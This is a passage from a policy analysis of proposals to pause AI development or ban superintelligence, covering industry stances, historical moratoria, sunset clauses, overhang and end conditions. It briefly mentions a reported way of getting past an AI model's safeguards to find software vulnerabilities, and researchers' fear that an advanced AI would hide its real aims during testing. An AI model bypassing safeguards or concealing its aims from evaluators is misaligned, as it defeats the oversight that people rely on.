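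Karpf doubts that Amodei should set the pace, pointing out that Anthropic leads the race he wants to slow. Rules that slowed everyone equally might preserve that lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objects that Amodei asks for too little. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risks very small, and wants an immediate pause on AI research and development. Going by the model, a typical developer would prefer a permanent ban on only superintelligence if that pause lasted more than about four years.

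Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes even a slowdown. "Run as fast as you can," he told a San Francisco conference three days after Amodei's first essay, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to every side in the race, so it loses sales when they all slow down together. The assurance that rivals will stop too matters a lot to AI labs, but it gives Huang no reason to accept a slowdown.

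At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies could sign the accord without giving up any future product. Experts quoted in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (PBS News, 2026) thought the two companies were trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

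### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors have funded opposing sides of a dispute over ordinary regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who favor light national rules over stricter laws that vary by state. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

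The donors committed this money before Sanders introduced either of his bills, so it doesn't show whether they fear a ban more than a pause. But some of them are willing to pay to defeat much milder measures. Those donors would presumably oppose both halves of the Sanders–Casar bill, and could spend far more if either came close to a vote. Donors might also become less divided, because a company that pays to promote safety rules wouldn't necessarily support a halt.

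No trade association appears to have said publicly which half of the bill it likes less. The closest thing to direct evidence is a secondhand objection to a mandatory domestic pause, which Casar relayed and Roll Call reported.

### Why some companies might prefer a ban

Companies that earn their money from current or specialized AI have the most to gain from a permanent ban, if it exempts their products. A maker of medical-imaging software might lose nothing, and could benefit if investors moved money out of superintelligence research. Large cloud companies might also save money. If each spends heavily on research mainly because the others do, a ban they all obeyed would let them spend less without falling behind.

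Companies could also find a ban easier to plan around than a pause. Suppose the government announces a six-month pause, and investors see a one-in-five chance that it will last ten years. At a 12 percent discount rate, the expected cost is about 19 percent of a company's value (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 70), three times the cost of a pause that is certain to end on time. A company that owes less than 19 percent of its value to superintelligence would lose less under a permanent ban. Anthropic seems to recognize the problem of uncertainty. Lawfare quotes it as saying that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

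But a ban gives investors this certainty only if they know what it covers. Roll Call reports that the Sanders–Casar ban would also cover systems that can modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A company that sells a general-purpose model might not know whether its next version would be banned. Its investors would then face an indefinite threat to ordinary products as well as a permanent ban on superintelligence, which could be worse for them than a pause with a firm end date.

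## Do temporary pauses lead to permanent bans?

Some temporary pauses have become permanent bans, while others ended as planned or collapsed. Pauses usually became permanent when supporters could block attempts to end them, or when the restricted industry declined or found a substitute for what it had given up. Most of the others ended because somebody wrote rules for resuming the work or because a rival stopped cooperating. A short AI pause could end or become permanent, depending on its design.

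| Pause | Stated length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| German nuclear reactors, March 2011 | Three months | Eight reactors never restarted; the last three in the country closed in April 2023 |
| Commercial whaling, agreed in 1982 | No end date, but a review by 1990 | Still in force in 2026 |
| American nuclear tests, October 1992 | Nine months | Presidents kept it going for more than thirty years |
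| US taxes on internet access, October 1998 | Three years | Congress renewed it several times, then made it permanent in 2016 |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, July 1974 | Until scientists could assess or contain the hazards | Ended in February 1975 |
| US funding for gain-of-function research, October 2014 | Until the government had a new policy | Ended in December 2017 |
| American, British and Soviet nuclear tests, late 1958 | One year in the original American offer | Soviet tests ended it in September 1961 |
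| Access to two Anthropic models, June 2026 | None announced | Ended after 18 days |

### Pauses that hardened

Germany announced its pause on 14 March 2011, three days after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. According to BASE's *After Fukushima*, an official history, the seven oldest reactors had to stop for three months while experts reviewed the safety of every plant. An eighth reactor was already offline. None of the eight restarted, because on 30 June parliament voted to phase out nuclear power.

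The safety review gave Germany's parliament little reason to phase out nuclear power. The German Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan* records that the experts thought German plants were better prepared than Fukushima for floods and power failures. A separate ethics commission conceded that the risks might not have changed, but said that people's perception of them had, and recommended a phase-out within a decade. The Associated Press (2011) reported that tens of thousands of people had repeatedly demonstrated for a quick shutdown, and *Post Fukushima, Germany and Italy lead retreat from nuclear energy* (Yurman, 2011) described a surge in support for the Green Party.

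Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium is the most popular example of a pause that became a ban, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002. That law forbade new plants and gave existing ones an average life of 32 years. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended those lives in December 2010, and a 2011 law canceled the extension. The pause therefore helped restore an older policy that a party and a protest movement already supported. The Fukushima accident might have had the same effect without any pause, though keeping eight idle reactors closed was probably easier than closing eight working ones.

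The reactors stayed closed even though a court found that the authorities had broken the law during the pause by closing the Biblis plant without consulting its owner, RWE (World Nuclear News, *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*). The ruling allowed RWE to seek damages. Germany's Constitutional Court later upheld most of the 2011 law but required "reasonable" compensation for the companies (World Nuclear News, *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim*).

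The whaling moratorium had no expiry date, so it would continue unless somebody ended it. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which governs whaling under a 1946 treaty, voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* committed the Commission to assess the effects by 1990 and "consider" other limits. *The 'moratorium'*, also published by the Commission, calls the decision a "pause" and explains that better science might have allowed some whaling to resume.

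The Commission's scientists devised a cautious method for calculating safe catches, and the chair of the scientific committee resigned in 1993 in protest at the delay in accepting it. The Commission accepted the method in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial quota. By the early 1990s many member governments opposed whaling in principle, so no estimate of whale numbers would have satisfied them.

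The voting rule protected the moratorium even when its support weakened. Adopting the moratorium took three-quarters of the votes, and lifting it takes the same share, so slightly more than a quarter of the votes is enough to keep it. In 2006 whaling countries and their allies won a vote, 33 to 32, on a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary, but it stayed in force. The latest attempt to reopen commercial whaling failed in the autumn of 2026, when its sponsors withdrew their resolution on the last day of the Commission's meeting, as Kessler (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*.

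The moratorium has lasted partly because it doesn't bind everyone. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union lodged objections, which exempted them, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru and Japan later withdrew theirs, but Norway and Russia did not. Japan announced in 2018 that it would leave the Commission and resume commercial whaling in its own waters. Kämmerer (2026), in *Die Internationale Walfangkommission (IWC)*, counts three countries that still hunt whales. The moratorium can still work for the other countries while a few hunt, but one country building a superintelligence could defeat the purpose of an AI ban.

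The American nuclear test moratorium began as a nine-month halt that Congress imposed in October 1992. The law then allowed up to 15 more tests and prohibited any after September 1996 unless another country tested. President Bill Clinton conducted none of those tests. He extended the halt in 1993, continued it after China tested that October, and in 1995 extended it again until a global test ban treaty could take effect. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never taken effect.

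By then the law no longer barred American nuclear tests, because India and Pakistan had triggered its exception by testing in 1998. The United States held back for other reasons. It had already carried out more than a thousand tests, more than any other country, and it benefited if nobody held new ones. The government also paid its weapons laboratories to check old warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. The laboratories kept their budgets and scientists, and each year their directors told the president whether they needed a test. President Trump ordered new tests in October 2025, though his energy secretary said they would not involve nuclear explosions.

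Congress's ban on taxing internet access is the clearest case of a pause that lawmakers repeatedly renewed. A 1998 law barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on access. Congress extended it in 2001, let it lapse for about a year from November 2003, then revived it. After more extensions, some lasting only a few months, Congress made it permanent in February 2016. Renewal was popular because expiry could have raised customers' bills, and most states had never collected the tax, so they had no revenue to lose.

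The law restrained governments for the benefit of an industry, which grew enormously under it and lobbied for renewal. A pause would restrain the AI industry instead. Some companies might still want to extend it, such as those that sell older models or hope to catch up, but the companies with the most money at stake would probably oppose an extension.

### Pauses that ended or broke

Recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms, began in the early 1970s. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone some of the riskier experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Almost all scientists seem to have complied. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the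 risk of each experiment, but that a few of the most dangerous experiments should still not be done.

The researchers who had paused their work were eager to resume it, and they wrote the conditions for doing so. They could also address the hazard by using weakened bacteria that would die outside a laboratory. American funding rules followed in 1976 and became looser over the next few years as experience with the research eased early fears.

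The pause on gain-of-function research followed a similar course, although the government imposed it. These experiments can make a virus more dangerous or contagious to study how it might evolve. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped funding such work on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and officials later exempted ten of them. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. The COVID-19 pandemic led to another halt, which Trump ordered in May 2025 after years of argument over whether such research had caused the outbreak.

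The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 broke down in less than three years. President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a permanent ban. All three had stopped testing by early November. Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to test again but would give notice first. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, with a large series of tests that it had evidently been preparing for months. The United States followed two weeks later.

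No treaty obliged the United States, the Soviet Union or Britain to continue the pause in nuclear testing they began in 1958, and they had not agreed on how to inspect one another. After the pause ended, President John F. Kennedy said the United States should never again accept a moratorium without inspection. Yet in 1963 the same three countries signed a treaty with no end date that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Whether the 1958 pause counts as a failure therefore depends on how long a period one considers. The earlier talks had given the negotiators drafts to work from, but the Cuban missile crisis and public fear of radioactive fallout probably did more to produce the treaty.

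### The withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been released three days earlier. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after learning of an Amazon report on a way to get around Fable's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities.

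The order is a poor test of how a halt to frontier training would end, because it limited access to AI and did not stop its development. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a restriction on who could use two finished models and mentions no limit on training new ones. The company's other models stayed on sale. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it could have slowed research if it had lasted for months.

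The government let some American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned to the public on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, and it had promised the government earlier access to future models. It had also found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. A national pause on training would face the same problem if foreign companies offered comparable models.

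Customers regained roughly what they had lost, but the government kept more influence over new releases. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes an "uneasy truce" in which Anthropic would work more closely with the White House. On the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to vetted organizations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying such a process should not become "the long-term default".

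By August the government had reportedly completed an unpublished "voluntary framework" for frontier models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes it as voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also calls it a de facto licensing system. The withdrawal doesn't fully explain the framework, because Trump had signed the order behind it ten days before the withdrawal. But the sequence resembles the two biology cases, in which lasting oversight replaced a temporary halt and most of the work continued.

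### What makes a pause last

A pause is more likely to survive if its opponents have to act to end it. Whaling countries needed a three-quarters vote to lift the whaling moratorium, whereas supporters of the internet tax ban had to return to Congress every few years to renew it. They kept winning, so a popular measure can survive an expiry date. Sanders' data-center bill is closer to the whaling moratorium, because the halt would continue until Congress expressly ended it. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have needed a new agreement to continue.

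Whether a pause becomes permanent also depends on whether the industry shrinks or waits to resume. German power companies began dismantling their reactors, making a return more expensive each year. In World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026), former plant managers say the reactors could run again but admit that the operators have no interest in restarting them under current rules. Soviet weapons designers, by contrast, used the 1958 pause to prepare for the next round of tests.

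AI companies would probably wait out a six-month pause. They would keep their chips, data and most of their staff, and could use the time to plan larger training runs. After several years, though, researchers might have moved to other fields and investors to other industries. Those who remained would have less money for lobbying, and more of the public would have careers and habits that didn't depend on better AI. So a pause may need to last a fairly long time before it becomes hard to lift, and a company that expects this has a reason to oppose even the first extension.

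Supporters may lose interest once they have won something. The American movement against nuclear testing shrank after the 1963 treaty, although tests continued underground for almost three more decades. The treaty had removed the fallout that frightened parents, and few people worried as much about underground explosions. Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium was too short for supporters to lose interest, and television showed the wrecked Fukushima reactors throughout. An AI pause might calm the public as the test treaty did, unless a serious incident reminded people why they had wanted the pause.

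New institutions can help make a pause permanent or help end it. American weapons laboratories received money for a substitute for nuclear testing, so they could accept a permanent halt to tests without closing. At Asilomar, scientists created a procedure for approving experiments, which made it safe and respectable to resume them. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill looks more like Asilomar because it would give way to licensing, and officials who review applications will presumably approve some of them. An agency that paid AI researchers to do safety work on existing models would be closer to the weapons laboratories, and might make a long halt easier to accept.

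### Barnett's warning about an indefinite pause

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a pause in AI could become indefinite. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of legal limits that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end date. Governments could impose such limits through an openly indefinite ban, but he also described two ways they could reach the same result without announcing it.

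In one scenario, governments adopt a temporary pause and keep extending it. Barnett thinks they might do so by default if ending the pause required proof of safety. Some researchers fear that an advanced AI would hide its real aims during testing, and he doubts that anyone could rule this out in six months or perhaps even in decades. People with unrelated reasons to dislike AI, such as fear for their jobs, could also take over the campaign and keep the pause going.

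A long pause could also become riskier to end. If companies acquired better chips and found better training methods during the pause, lifting it might let them train far more powerful systems almost at once. Governments that foresaw this jump might put off lifting the pause, which would make the eventual jump larger still. The older cases don't have quite this problem. Resuming whaling after forty years, for example, would not produce a fleet many times more effective than if the hunt had never stopped.

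In the other, AI remains legal but the rules become too strict for anyone to follow. Barnett compares this to nuclear power in the United States, where companies may build reactors but total capacity has barely grown since 1990. He rightly blames regulators only in part, because cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand also discouraged construction. Anthropic raised a similar worry about the June order. It said no company can currently make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, and that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government did not apply it that way and accepted a better filter, which suggests officials will relax an impossible standard when a popular product depends on it.

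Barnett presents this as a danger. He thinks a ban lasting decades would deny people enormous wealth and better medicine, and might require a worldwide police state as AI became cheaper to train. People who want superintelligence banned for good could read the same argument as a reason to campaign for a pause. But they can't easily hide that hope, and if companies and legislators come to see a six-month pause as the start of a permanent one, they will fight it almost as hard as they would fight a permanent ban.

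To support his case, Barnett sorts past moratoria into those that governments quickly lifted and those that became indefinite bans. He puts the 1958 nuclear test pause in the second group because of the 1963 treaty, but he omits that the pause collapsed in 1961 and that the world's nuclear powers carried out more tests the following year than in any other. A pause can also fail because one party breaks it, and competition between the United States and China makes this outcome at least as relevant to AI as the other two.

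### Why the cases can't give a rate

Four of the seven older pauses hardened, but that 57 percent is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an AI pause would. The seven were chosen because they are well known and ended differently. Even with a random sample of seven past pauses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 90 percent.

People also don't remember a random sample of past pauses. Suppose that governments adopt 100 pauses and ten become permanent. If historians write about half of the permanent ones and one in fifteen of the rest, they will discuss five that became permanent and six that ended. A reader would think that almost half of pauses become permanent, rather than one in ten. The bias could run the other way if scholars were drawn to pauses that collapsed dramatically. Researchers could avoid it by choosing a category in advance, such as every halt that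 American cities placed on new data centers in a given year, and following each one to its end. This would give the actual rate for that category, though it might be a poor guide to superintelligence.

Even a reliable estimate of how often bans follow pauses would not show that pauses cause bans. Fukushima led to both the German pause and much of the support for the phase-out, just as an AI disaster might lead to a pause first and a ban later. To isolate the effect of a pause, researchers would need to compare governments that paused after a scare with similar governments that did not. Italy provides limited evidence. It had no working reactors to suspend in 2011, but it put its plans for new ones on hold after Fukushima, and voters rejected them in a referendum that June. Italians had also voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, so Italy, like Germany, already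 had an anti-nuclear movement that could use the accident to press its case.

In the earlier invented example, a permanent ban expected to last fifteen years yielded 0.45 expected years of restraint and a one-year pause yielded 0.3, but that comparison ignored whatever followed the pause. Let h be the amount by which adopting the pause raises the probability of a later fifteen-year ban. The pause then yields 0.3 × (1 + 15h) expected years, which exceeds the ban's 0.45 if h is more than one in thirty, or about 3 percent. If a pause would instead satisfy the public and make a later ban less likely, h is negative and the ban's advantage grows. The historical cases are too few and too varied to show whether a pause would make an AI ban more or less likely.

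## What goes wrong when a pause has an end date or an end condition?

If a pause has a fixed end date, everyone knows when to be ready to restart, and opponents can end it by blocking its renewal. An end condition avoids setting a known date, but the pause then depends on whoever judges whether the condition has been met. A permanent ban has neither weakness, though lawmakers would find it harder to correct if it turned out to be a mistake.

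### The last-period problem

Suppose two AI companies agree to stop training new models for twelve months and spend the time on shared safety research. In any month, either company can quietly use its staff and chips to prepare for the restart instead, for example by generating training data or testing better methods. If both do the safety research, each gains 3 points that month. If only one prepares for the restart, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If both prepare, each gains 1. At the end of each month, each company learns what the other did. If one broke the agreement, the other prepares for the restart in every remaining month.

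A company that breaks the promise in month 6 gains 2 extra points but then loses 2 in each of the next six months. If it waits until month 12, it gains the 2 points and loses nothing, since no months remain. Its rival can work this out too, so both prepare in month 12. In month 11, each company therefore knows that cooperation will end next month whatever it does, so it has no reason to wait. The same reasoning applies to month 10, and so on back to month 1. The companies end up with 12 points each, when they could have earned 36.

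This is the last-period problem, and it arises because both companies know the end date. If there were always a 90 percent chance that the pause would continue for another month, a company that broke its promise would still gain 2 points but would lose an expected 18 (2 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1). In this example, the companies can keep cooperating if that chance is at least 50 percent.

People playing repeated games with a known end in laboratories usually cooperate until a few rounds before the last, so it is too pessimistic to predict that a pause would collapse completely. But if cooperation broke down in the last two or three months of a six-month pause, much of its benefit would be lost.

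Some preparation for the end of a pause would be hard to forbid. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers a pause during which companies must use all their computing power to serve customers. It warns that companies might still generate data for later training, or have an outside firm generate it for them. The group would make companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' conversations. Even then, engineers could keep thinking about better methods.

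A planned restart can also be years away. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the same group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under its plan, the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart five years later, so both would have ample time to prepare.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan studies whether such a pause could last by modeling a 36-month pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. If the rival secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. Because both countries keep adding chips, it would need only 8.6 months if it waited until month 12, and 5.7 months if it waited until month 24.

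The leader then has less time to catch the cheating and respond, so deterring it takes more inspection. In Gan's main example, after month 18.9, inspection costs more than the pause is worth to either country. Halving the cost extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration.

Growing computing power causes this problem, so a permanent ban on training would have it too unless the ban also limited chips. A fixed end date helps a little near the end of a pause, because it makes starting a secret training program less worthwhile. In the version with cheaper inspection, a rival that starts after month 31.8 doesn't have time to catch up before the leader may legally restart. The last months are still the best time to stockpile openly.

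### Will progress jump when a pause ends?

Critics of short pauses also worry about the jump in progress that Barnett feared after a long pause. They call the unused computing power that would cause this jump "overhang". Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, gives overhang as one reason no participant argued for a simple six-month pause.

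Gan estimates the effect in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). He assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speeds up with its square root, so a company that paused for a year would return with four times the computing power and do research twice as fast. In his scenario, going from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months without a pause. Under these assumptions, a one-year pause at the start would delay the more capable AI by only about five months. If computing power kept doubling through a five-year pause, the same progress would take about one month once work resumed. That estimate is probably too extreme, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them.

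History offers little support for the worry that progress will jump to catch up once a pause ends. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* concludes that there are none. A discussion of the article mentions land speed records as a partial exception, though the catch-up did not last. But AI could differ from older technologies, because a company can immediately run new software on chips it has stored.

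The size of the jump would depend on whether companies resume their old rate of progress or catch up to where they would have been. *Cruxes for overhang* puts the answer "somewhere in the middle". *Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that a pause does harm from the claim that it helps less than it seems to. If a one-year pause delays dangerous AI by only five months, it has less than half its apparent benefit, but it still helps.

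Faster progress after a pause might not be more dangerous overall. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company then spends less time with each dangerous model. A pause that starts after about month 13 increases the risk. Both results assume that doubling the speed of progress no more than doubles the danger it adds each month, and people who fear a jump would dispute that.

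Governments could reduce the overhang by limiting chips or data centers as well as training. Chipmakers, builders and power companies would then join the opposition, so a pause that ended more safely would be harder to adopt.

### Letting a law lapse

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen distinguishes the effort needed to enact a law from the effort needed to defend it against repeal. He thinks a temporary law is almost certainly easier to enact the first time. But its supporters must work to get it enacted again when it expires.

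Opponents of a three-year law have little reason to spend money on repealing it in the second year, because they can block its renewal more cheaply in the third. But Gersen expects them to treat a ten-year law as permanent at first. A short AI pause might therefore face little organized resistance until its renewal came up.

A law with an expiry date can end even when its opponents are too weak to repeal it, as the American ban on assault weapons did. In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The House of Representatives voted to repeal the ban in 1996, but the Senate never took up the repeal. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban, as part of a bill that then failed. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban lapsed that September.

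Several of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers outlasted their original end date. Congress passed the act after the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and set these powers to expire at the end of 2005. It extended them for three months, then made most of them permanent in March 2006 and kept renewing the rest. When three powers lapsed in June 2015, Congress restored them within days, in a law that also stopped the government from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The three lapsed again in March 2020, after the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal.

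Intelligence agencies wanted these powers and could warn legislators that they would be blamed for an attack if the powers expired. No agency had a similar stake in the gun ban, and its opponents were well organized. Like the gun ban, an AI pause would restrict an industry that can pay for lobbyists, while its benefits would be spread across the public. A new AI regulator might fight for renewal as the intelligence agencies did, at least if it needed the pause to do its job.

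Even a popular pause could fail if it needed frequent renewal. Suppose Congress had to renew it every year and each vote had an 80 percent chance of success. The pause would have about a 33 percent chance of surviving five votes (0.8⁵). A law with no expiry date and a 5 percent risk of repeal each year would have about a 77 percent chance of lasting five years (0.95⁵).

### When an expiry date wins votes

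Sunset clauses can help a bill pass by reassuring doubters that they will get a second chance to stop it. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) reports that the economists Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel examined 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009. Of those with a time limit, 13 percent became law, compared with 5 percent of the others. Fagan and Bilgel estimated that adding a sunset clause to a bill with no other time limit raised its chance of passing by about 60 percent. But their model assumes that expiry dates make laws easier to enact, and routine funding bills that Congress has to pass often have time limits anyway.

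Underhill and Ayres tested the effect on 1,639 ordinary American adults by asking them about a proposed health law, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, or legal sites for injecting drugs. Some participants read that the law would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, others that it would expire unless the health department certified that it had worked, and the rest that it had no expiry date.

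Neither kind of expiry increased support overall. Both increased support for conservative laws, largely because liberals became more willing to accept them, but neither made conservatives more willing to accept liberal laws. If Republicans see an AI pause as a liberal cause, a sunset clause might do little to win the votes the pause most needs. However, the participants were online volunteers judging health policy. Legislators negotiate laws for a living and may value the chance to vote again more than they did.

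The hypothetical ban described earlier had a 3 percent chance of adoption and an average life of fifteen years. If a five-year sunset raised the chance of adoption to 4.8 percent, the ban would have to last about 9.4 years on average to yield as much expected restraint. Congress would therefore need to have about a 47 percent chance of renewing it each time it was due to expire.

Gersen thinks legislators should usually prefer temporary laws for new and uncertain risks, because they can correct an overreaction once they know more. Kysar (2011), a critic of sunset clauses, doubts that they tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Underhill and Ayres also cite her argument that an approaching expiry date lets legislators extract concessions from interest groups that want the law to continue. If an AI pause were about to expire, supporters of renewal would have to make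 those concessions, perhaps by exempting a company in an influential senator's state.

*After the sunset* presents evidence that temporary laws can also affect behavior after they expire, and Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, suggest using such laws as a kind of nudge. AI companies might keep cheap safety practices they adopted during a pause. They would be less likely to keep avoiding large training runs, because the first company to resume them would gain an advantage.

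### Who decides that a condition holds?

An end condition can work well when a law names who will judge whether it has been met and those judges are able to tell. In December 2010 Congress voted to let gay Americans serve openly in the military, but the old policy would end only after the president, the defense secretary and the country's top military officer certified that the forces were ready. They did so the following July, and the policy ended in September. All three already supported the change, and they could check whether the forces had finished training for it. For the conditions proposed for AI, it is less obvious who should judge, and judging whether they have been met would be much harder.

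The 2025 Statement makes broad scientific consensus a condition for lifting the ban but leaves open which scientists would count. Many of the leading experts on the most powerful models work for the companies that want to build superintelligence, and excluding them would remove much of the relevant expertise. A government could also get the answer it wanted by choosing who sits on the panel.

The scientists would also need to agree on what evidence shows that a system is safe. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project suggests that independent assessors estimate each company's risk and average their results. As an example of a legal limit, it gives a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, or about 11 percent over a year. It contrasts this with American aviation rules, which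 allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Scientists could therefore agree on a system's risk and still disagree about whether to call it safe.

The company closest to superintelligence would gain most from a finding that superintelligence was safe, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for favorable results. A company far behind might want the ban to stay until it caught up. In the 2023 debate, the AI researcher Nora Belrose predicted that lifting a pause would become a culture-war issue with little connection to safety research. David Manheim, another participant, was more hopeful. He concluded that most of the disagreement was about what AI would do rather than values, and that most pessimists would accept evidence that a specific system was safe.

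A government could measure **strong public buy-in** with a referendum, an election or polls. Polls are the easiest to manipulate, since support for the same AI ban was 63 or 21 percent depending on the alternative pollsters offered. Companies could also advertise heavily before the vote or poll and stop once the ban had ended.

Even a precise threshold for public support could be met by chance if companies could keep commissioning polls. Suppose 58 percent of the public support building superintelligence and the law requires 60 percent in a poll of 1,000 people. Any one poll would have about a 10 percent chance of reaching the threshold. A company that could commission a poll every month and needed only one to succeed would have about a 72 percent chance of ending the ban within a year. Requiring several independent polls, or a referendum on a date fixed in advance, would prevent this.

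**Until a regulator has set rules.** This is the most concrete of the three conditions, because anyone can check whether an agency exists and has published rules. Sanders and Casar propose ending their pause this way. But a president who wanted AI development to resume could appoint friendly officials who would quickly publish weak rules. A president who wanted the pause to continue could leave posts empty, and senators could also prolong it by refusing to confirm nominees.

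If a pause ended once a regulator was in place, AI companies would have a reason to help set one up, which they might otherwise resist. They would also have a reason to prefer quick rules to good ones. Astral Codex Ten suggests that strict regulation might prove more stable than a complete stop, because many industries stay heavily regulated for decades and few people complain. If so, the pause would end on schedule and leave behind regulation that is easier to defend.

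### Tests that nobody can pass

If a condition has a 2 percent chance of being met each year, a ban that depends on it will last fifty years on average. If nobody can ever meet it, the ban is effectively permanent. Barnett warned that requiring proof of safety could have this result.

A broad ban could prevent the research needed to meet its own end condition. Several participants in the 2023 debate thought safety researchers learn more when they have advanced models to study. If they were right, a ban on all new frontier training would leave researchers with only older models, and they might never gather the evidence needed to lift the ban. A ban on superintelligence alone would allow more research, but nobody could test a superintelligence directly until one was built.

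A conditional ban differs politically from a permanent one even if its test is impossible to pass. Its supporters have promised to accept superintelligence under some circumstances, so opponents can keep claiming that those circumstances have arrived, and a new government could appoint judges who agree. If the public comes to think the test was never meant to be passed, supporters may also lose the trust of people who accepted the ban because it had a test.

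The best defense of end conditions is that they tie a restriction to the reason for it. People who want superintelligence built only once it is safe have no reason to support a ban after that point, and an end condition assures them that the ban would end then. The condition also gives companies a reason to pay for safety research, since success would let them back into the market.

Regular review can also keep a limit legitimate. When the first Congress debated a tax on imports in 1789, Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts warned that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block a repeal. A permanent AI ban could similarly remain in force after losing majority support. Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding because it would force legislators to reconsider the army and vote on it in public. Manheim doubted that governments would keep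 an AI pause in place indefinitely once everyone agreed it was pointless, but a scheduled vote would reduce the need to trust them to end it.

### Four ways to end a limit

| Design | If nobody acts | Who can end the limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | It ends | Anyone who can block renewal | Companies prepare for a known date |
| Automatic renewal after a scheduled review | It continues | A legislature that votes to end it | The review may become a formality |
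| Supermajority to lift | It continues | A large majority | It can outlast its reason |
| Independent panel | It continues | The panel, or whoever appoints it | Companies and politicians press the members |

Of the ways to end a pause, automatic expiry reassures doubters the most, but it also makes the pause hardest to keep in place. Under the US Senate's filibuster rule, 41 of the 100 senators can block most bills, so they could block a bill to renew a temporary pause or to repeal a permanent ban.

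Automatic renewal makes the limit much more durable, but the reviews may achieve little. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarizes research on American states, which found that sunset laws work best when expiry is a credible threat and legislators must actively choose to renew. A review that ends in renewal unless someone objects meets neither condition. Congress could at least require a recorded vote, so that members would have to defend their position.

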